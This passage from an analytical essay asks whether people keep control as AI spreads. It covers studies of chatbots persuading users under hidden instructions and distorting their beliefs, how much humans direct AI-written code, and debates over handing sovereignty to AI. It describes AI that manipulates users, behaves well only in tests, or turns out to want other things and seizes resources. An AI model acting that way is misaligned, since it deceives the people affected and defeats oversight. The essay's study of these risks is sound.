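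These results make a chatbot company's secret instructions look less dangerous than laboratory studies suggest. They are less reassuring about Birch, where the AI can bring up data centres itself. In another part of the experiment, where the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, a hidden instruction to praise social media had about five times the effect of the one about basic income, and much of this effect remained three weeks later. Participants also knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it. Birch's owner would probably have to keep the campaign going because the effects of persuasion fade, but an owner who controls the news can do that.

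People also ask AI to shape their judgments. *Who's in Charge?* found that about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users asked Claude whether a partner was manipulating them, or sent messages Claude had written without changing a word. Severe cases were rare, but at the study's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would risk badly distorting someone's beliefs in about 76,000 of them.

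Some people who sent messages that Claude wrote regretted it at once, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me". Most people who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement kept believing them. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they could recognise one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Their method is therefore best at finding influence that people later reject, and would miss cases where an AI system changed someone's values so successfully that the person had no regrets.

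### Signs of human involvement in AI development

Companies that build AI with AI also face the question of who decides. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed people. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains the figure. By September, AI was completing 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished work to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts.

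The figure shows that people were involved but not how much they decided. An engineer who types "carry on" three times has given three rounds of instructions, while one who specifies exactly what she wants in a single message may produce a change that counts as autonomous. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities. That could be true even if people steer most code changes, and neither statement shows who chooses which changes are worth making.

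Reports that people review AI's work leave a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. Developers review all the AI-written code, but the figures don't show how many mistakes they catch.

An approval rate can't show this either. Imagine two reviewers who each check 1,000 changes written by AI. Their manager has secretly planted errors in 40 of them.

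| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Planted errors caught | 36 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Reviewer A catches 90% of the planted errors. If the other 14 changes she rejects contain real errors, and she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 16 real errors and she missed one or two. Reviewer B catches 5% of the planted errors, as he would by rejecting 5% of the changes at random. Judged only by their approval rates, they would seem equally careful.

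Planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of mistake that managers think to plant, and a capable AI might make other kinds. They also test only whether reviewers notice faults, not whether reviewers have any say over what the AI works on. To test that, a manager could plant a well-made change that serves the wrong goal, such as one that makes a product faster when the team had decided to make it more private. If nobody objects, the team's stated goals may not be guiding the work.

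Outsiders will learn about such tests only if companies report them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) proposed that AI companies give governments and other selected outsiders information about the systems they use internally, since a company could automate much of its AI research without the public knowing. A report on automated AI development would be more useful if it included both the share of work that people approved and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. It could also list recent cases in which people changed a project's direction against the AI's recommendation. A long list wouldn't prove that people were in charge, but outsiders would have good reason to question a company that couldn't name any.

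### Combining the tests

Reflective endorsement and reversibility work best together. Approval from Cedar's residents would mean more if they could run the town without AI, because they would then be choosing to keep it. In Birch, residents' right to hold another vote would mean more if they also got news from someone other than the data centre's owner. Counterfactual influence helps in both towns, as long as we ask about the wishes people had before the AI began to change those wishes.

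A veto is mainly useful for gaining time, because it lets people stop a decision while they find out how it was made. A shrinking range of options can give early warning, since people may lose an option long before anyone wants to use it. Nobody had wanted Cedar's council to meet that year, so it could have disappeared without complaint. Neither test is enough alone, because Birch passes both.

People could pass all five tests even if an AI system had slowly taught them what to want, as long as they knew this and approved. The grateful pupils of a good teacher could pass too, and the tests don't distinguish between the two cases. They are meant to show whether people decide, not how well. It would still help to know how much the AI had changed what people want, which requires comparing them with people it hadn't influenced. Velez and colleagues could measure such a small shift only because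 some participants used a chatbot without the secret instruction. If everyone came to rely on the same few AI systems, nobody would be left to compare them with.

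## Whether a good future requires human control

People can pass all five tests and still decide to do something terrible. In 427 BC the citizens of Athens voted to kill every man in Mytilene, a city that had rebelled against them, and sent a ship with the order. The next day they regretted it, reversed the decision and sent a second ship, which according to Thucydides arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Eleven years later the Athenians captured Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children, and this time they did not reverse their decision. They could have changed their minds both times, but the ability to correct a decision helps only when people come to think it was wrong.

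So control doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Whether a good outcome requires control is harder to say. Each cell of this table describes a possible future:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control of the future** | Countries govern themselves, use AI to cure most diseases, and drop policies that fail | A large majority directs its AI systems perfectly and votes, election after election, to keep a minority in forced labour |
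| **People lose control of the future** | AI systems govern and nobody can dismiss them, but people live long, peaceful lives and do as they like in private | AI systems that people trusted turn out to want something else, and leave people too little land and energy to live on |

The forced labourers have no share in the majority's control. A stricter definition of human control could require that everyone has a say, but everyone might still agree to mistreat beings who can't vote. People already kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life in cramped sheds, and few voters object.

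Most of the disagreement is about a future in which AI systems govern and people live well. Some people would aim for it. Others think it would be good but that nobody could be sure of getting it, so they make an instrumental case for human control, as a way to prevent bad outcomes. Supporters of the intrinsic case argue that people who don't govern themselves lack something important, even if governing themselves would give them worse results.

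### Control as insurance

People might test an AI system for years without discovering that it behaves well only in tests. They might also give it exactly the values they intended and realise a generation later that those values were wrong. If Europeans in 1750 had built an AI to enforce their moral views permanently, it might still be enforcing slavery.

Suppose a society can keep control, hand over authority with the right to take it back, or hand it over permanently. The numbers below are invented and stand for how good each outcome would be.

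| | The AI is as good as people thought | The AI is much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 80 | 80 |
| Revocable handover | 95 | 60 |
| Permanent handover | 100 | 0 |

If there is a 10% chance that people have misjudged the AI, the revocable handover is worth 91.5 on average (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60), the permanent one 90 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0), and keeping control 80. Below a chance of about 8%, the permanent handover is best. But a permanent mistake would affect every later generation, so 0 may be far too high a value for it. If such a mistake is valued at −1,000, the permanent handover is best only when the chance of a mistake is below about 0.5%.

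The instrumental case therefore weakens as people become more confident in the AI, and it disappears if they are completely certain. The same reasoning can also favor handing control to an AI, because human control has risks too. If people had a 0.5% chance of starting a nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 39%. Someone who believes this, and who trusts an AI to prevent the war, could consider a handover safer.

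### Self-rule with worse results

Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines in the last years of American rule, famously preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. In the usual version he added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, which is an instrumental reason for self-rule, though the preference alone sounds purely intrinsic.

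John Stuart Mill combined the two cases in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacked the old saying that a good despot would be the best ruler. He wrote that even a despot who made no mistakes would be a man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He expected people with no share in public decisions to think less and care less about anyone outside their families. A defender of AI government could reply that a good enough AI would notice this and find ways to keep people active.

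Suppose two countries are equally rich, peaceful and full of lively, public-spirited people, but one governs itself and an AI that nobody can dismiss governs the other. Anyone who thinks the second country lacks something values self-rule for its own sake.

It is still reasonable to ask how much self-rule is worth. Nearly five million children under five die each year, and few of their parents would accept those deaths for the sake of democracy. But AI can help develop a malaria vaccine without governing anyone. Self-rule does harm mainly through people's own decisions, as when governments go to war or voters refuse to fund the vaccine.

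### The sovereignty layer

The most detailed proposal for a handover, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, concerns decisions of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published it in July 2026 as a recommended scenario, not a prediction. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. They also make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. The plan is meant to avoid both human extinction and a world in which a tiny group controls the only superintelligent systems.

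In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how it ends. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development once systems are about as capable as the best human minds. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment. When people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. A president would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

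Alexander also explains why people couldn't prolong the pause for centuries. The treaty might collapse, as arms control treaties have. Each country might have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, which could be enough to build a dangerous AI after just over a decade. Chips and algorithms will improve until a university laboratory could train such a system. During the pause, people would also remain exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which a trustworthy AI might prevent.

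The two layers may be hard to keep apart. To refuse an order from someone attempting a coup, the AI has to decide who the lawful president is, and in a disputed election that may be the most important political question in the country. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which ordinary rules stop applying. By that definition, people who kept only the policy layer would have handed over sovereignty as well as the missiles.

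### An AI that arranges the world

Alexander defends handover more generally in *Against Against Handover* (2026), which sets out five versions of it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes him to favour the fifth, called "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People could ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, human governments still take part in planning after superintelligence arrives.

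Alexander's essay also treats the state as a service provider. If a state is only that, it makes sense to choose the best one available, just as most people care whether their tap water is clean and not who runs the waterworks. But customers have some power over a company because they can leave it or complain to someone who can punish it. After a permanent handover, people could neither leave their provider nor dismiss it. A state must also decide between people who want incompatible things, such as a motorway and a quiet valley. Part of what citizens want is to have a say in that decision, and nobody else can do that for them.

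### What the opponents object to

The writer Ruxandra Teslo opens her essay with an unnamed man who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her that permanent rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, though this figure is not a survey result.

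Teslo herself objects that even if handing control to AI went well, people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. A reliable test of benevolence would resolve that doubt, but not her objection about consent.

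Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that full alignment is impossible. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that struggle for control, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. He also argues that any permanent peace between these wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

This is a serious problem for an AI meant to serve humanity as a whole, but every government faces a version of it. A law on abortion or land also creates losers, who usually accept the law because they can campaign to change it. Zhou's argument therefore counts most strongly against handovers that nobody can undo.

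*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard in October. He notes that the views are his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the AI industry expect machines to replace humans as the driving force of society because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despised this view. He also said that someone told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

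That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about timing, but it doesn't show that people will keep their place in the end. Ball conceded this, saying that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors.

### Amodei's denial

On 25 November, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that governs society is very different from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

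Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's denial matches his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable because anyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a 2023 slide, which he doubts Anthropic fully approved. Zhou quotes an Anthropic slide from that year, presumably the same one, that envisioned a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Williams doesn't believe the denial and infers support for handover from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

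Amodei may mean what he says, and some of his colleagues may disagree. His distinction between tasks and government is also less clear than it looks, because a government is largely people completing tasks. If AI systems write a country's budget, inspect its factories and command its police, they are running the country even if nobody has made them its rulers.

### Limits without a plan

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman published their call for limits on superintelligence. Faisal quotes them as writing that they would rather never build it than build it "in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future". Alexander would hand over control to an AI once people had satisfied themselves that it was aligned. Altman and Brockman disagree with him about more than testing, because they warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI.

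OpenAI adds a second principle, that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Stephen Downes says the two principles are a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that couldn't demonstrate the safeguards would have to stop, but it is fair as long as nobody has defined "sufficient".

Amodei made his own proposal on the same day, calling for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He also delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Both men want to slow AI down, which gives people more time but leaves open who will be in charge when they reach superintelligence.

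Zvi Mowshowitz thinks nobody has answered that question. Most AI companies know that people don't want to hand control to AI, he writes, but they have nothing better to offer. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes that aligned AI systems can monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this would require limiting the pace of progress and doesn't know a good way to do that. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handing over control is worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

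His charge is about what is feasible, so it can't show that a handover would be good, just as lacking a cure doesn't stop a doctor from saying that a disease is bad. But the charge is a problem for opponents who want both superintelligence and human control. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who thinks handover is easy to oppose in principle but says that the organisations that give more of themselves to AI have been the ones to succeed.

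The best available plan for keeping people in control comes from supporters of an eventual handover. *AI 2040* describes how inspectors could track chips and hold every company below a shared ceiling, the kind of cap Barak lacks. Opponents of a handover could adopt this plan and stop before its last step, but they would then have to explain how to keep the treaty in force for much longer than Alexander thinks possible.

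### The kindly master

Philosophers were asking what is wrong with a benevolent ruler long before anyone proposed building an AI that could be one. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit describes a slave whose master is kindly and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, so freedom must require more than the absence of interference. The slave can do what he wants only with the master's permission, and has good reason to keep the master happy. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not living under anyone's unchecked power.

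An AI god that left everyone alone would be a kindly master, and in Pettit's view people would still be unfree if only its goodness held it back. The political philosopher Matthew Kramer disagrees. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily enslave a village but hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer argues that the villagers are hardly less free because the giant exists, since he is so unlikely to interfere. If people could prove that an AI would never harm them, they would be safer than the villagers.

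But the giant goes away, whereas an AI that governs would make decisions that people have to live with every day. If the giant stayed and ran the village, the villagers would have more reason to complain, even if he ran it well. Pettit asks for a check held by the people subject to the power. A proof that an AI would always step down after losing a vote might provide that check, but a proof that it would always be kind would not.

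Existing states don't fully meet this standard either, because any army strong enough to defend a country could also seize it. But soldiers can refuse orders, as the Soviet unit did in 1991. An AI that controlled every missile would have no such internal check unless somebody built one.

### Nozick's machines

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tested a different idea, that only people's experiences matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. He thinks we also want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank isn't any particular kind of person.

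Under most forms of handover to AI, people could still write real novels and make real friends, so the experience machine shows only that comfort isn't enough. Nozick's less famous result machine is a better comparison. It would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. An AI government that always did what people would have chosen after long and careful debate would be a result machine for politics. Nozick wrote that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us".

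His examples may not be as reliable as they seem. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that, by mistake, they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have chosen to leave. Perhaps people mostly prefer the life they already have. That would explain some of today's resistance to a handover. It would also mean that if people born after a handover were content, their contentment would be a poor reason to think the handover had benefited them.

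Nozick's machines also give a stronger reason to value a person's control over her own life than a society's control over its future. A woman who raises her children and runs her own bakery is living her own life, even if an AI sets the interest rate. Her vote in an electorate of 30 million would almost never have decided anything. If collective self-rule matters in itself, it can't be because each person has much influence. Pettit offers a better reason, that the baker and her neighbours have no master when they share power over whoever governs them.

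### Taking authority back

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people who had set up a sovereign couldn't lawfully get rid of it. John Locke replied in effect, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that rulers hold power in trust and that the people may remove them if they betray that trust. Handing control to AI permanently would follow Hobbes, whereas following Locke would mean that people could take it back.

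Locke's version may not be a handover at all. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and Parliament could take that power back with an ordinary law. Few people would say the Bank rules Britain. If people can recover their authority whenever they want, they have kept the final say and delegated the rest.

They also have to be able to use that power in practice, as Cedar's residents no longer could. People who delegate tasks can hand over control in this way without anyone deciding to.

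*AI 2040* faces a further problem, because giving missiles to an AI is meant to keep them from a reckless ruler, but a ruler who could revoke the arrangement would do that first. A rule might require two referendums, five years apart, before people could take the missiles back. That would stop a sudden coup and still leave people in charge in the long run. But the AI would have to respect the result, and people would have to trust it to do so.

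### Whether consent can bind later generations

If everyone alive in 2040 voted to hand control to AI permanently, people born later would be bound by a decision they had no vote in. Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a September 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long.

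Madison answered that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens. If people borrow money to fight off an invader, for instance, their children have good reason to help repay it. He also feared that a government would be too weak to be useful if it kept expiring, and he thought that people who left a law in place had tacitly accepted it.

Leaving a law in place is evidence that people accept it only if they could have repealed it. Americans have amended their constitution 27 times, so their leaving the rest alone is at least weak evidence that they accept it. After a permanent handover, people's silence would not be evidence that they accepted it, because they could not reverse it. Alexander expects that people may have stopped ageing by the time they have to make such choices, in which case those who agreed to the handover might still be alive to endorse it. Their children would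 still be bound by a decision they had not agreed to and could not undo.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill went further and denied that people may bind even themselves in this way. He thought the law should refuse to enforce a man's sale of himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. If a person can't permanently give away her own freedom, it is hard to see how she could give away her great-grandchildren's.

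But every generation unavoidably makes choices that later generations must live with. Nobody agreed to inherit nuclear weapons or a warmer climate. If refusing to hand over the missiles led to a nuclear war, the consequences for the survivors' children would be at least as permanent as those of handing them over. Consent therefore can't be the only test. It is a strong reason to prefer arrangements that later people can undo, but it doesn't settle what to do when every choice is partly irreversible.

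### Whether controlling AI is good

Both sides so far assume that people wrong nobody when they control an AI system. Nyholm questions this assumption in his paper on the value of control. He observes that writers on the risks of AI treat control as something people should have as much of as possible. In the rest of life, whether more control is good depends on what people control. Philosophers have long regarded self-control as a virtue, and perhaps as good in itself, but it is wrong to want complete control of another person.

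Nyholm applies this to robots that look and act like people. He thinks wanting complete control over such a robot is at least symbolically problematic, whether or not the robot has a mind, because it represents complete control over a human being. Controlling an AI that works more like an extension of its user might instead be a form of self-control, and therefore good. He calls the question of when complete control over AI is clearly good the "new control problem".

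Daniela Vacek replies in *Two Remarks on the New AI Control Problem* that people don't need complete control and that "considerable" control would be enough. She also denies that considerable control over another human being is wrong by default. Such control may be harmless or even desirable when one person is responsible for another's behaviour or acts through another. Parents, for example, control much of what their young children do. So an AI's resemblance to a person doesn't by itself make controlling it wrong.

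Vacek is right that the symbol can't settle the matter. But parents are supposed to use their control for the child's good and to give it up as the child grows. People who control AI do so mainly for their own benefit, and many of them hope to do so forever. If AI systems have interests of their own, their position would be more like that of an employee who can't resign than that of a child.

Nobody knows whether they do. If they do, Pettit's test applies in reverse, because people who treat an AI well but could delete it at any moment are its kindly masters. A world where humans control everything and are all happy might then belong in the table's "bad" column. Zhou thinks humans are right to put people first, as parents put their own children first. But most parents accept limits on what they may do to other people's children.

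AI systems with interests wouldn't automatically deserve power over human affairs. A company could run 100 billion copies of one system, and if each had a vote, they would outnumber all human voters combined. Children and animals have interests but can't vote, and laws against cruelty give them some protection. Similar laws could limit what people do to AI systems while still letting people stop a dangerous one.

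### What each side would add

Supporters of handover judge a future mainly by how well people live in it. The version in *AI 2040* leaves policy to humans but adds an AI that can stop them from destroying themselves, and enough openness that no single company or country controls that AI. Under Alexander's "God", humans give up control, but only after they are convinced that the AI is fully aligned. If they were wrong, they could be left with too little land and energy to live on and no way to regain control.

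Opponents would also require that people, including later generations, be able to dismiss whatever governs them. Altman and Brockman would also keep AI from advancing so far that people couldn't understand what they were controlling. These conditions rule out both futures in the table that lack human control, including the comfortable one. But they wouldn't free the forced labourers, because a majority that can dismiss its government may be happy with that government.

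To rule out that future, people would have to accept limits on how they use their control, to protect minorities and perhaps animals and AI systems. Constitutions and courts already try to impose such limits, but they often fail when a large majority opposes the limits. Supporters of a handover would have the limits enforced by an AI that the majority couldn't overrule.
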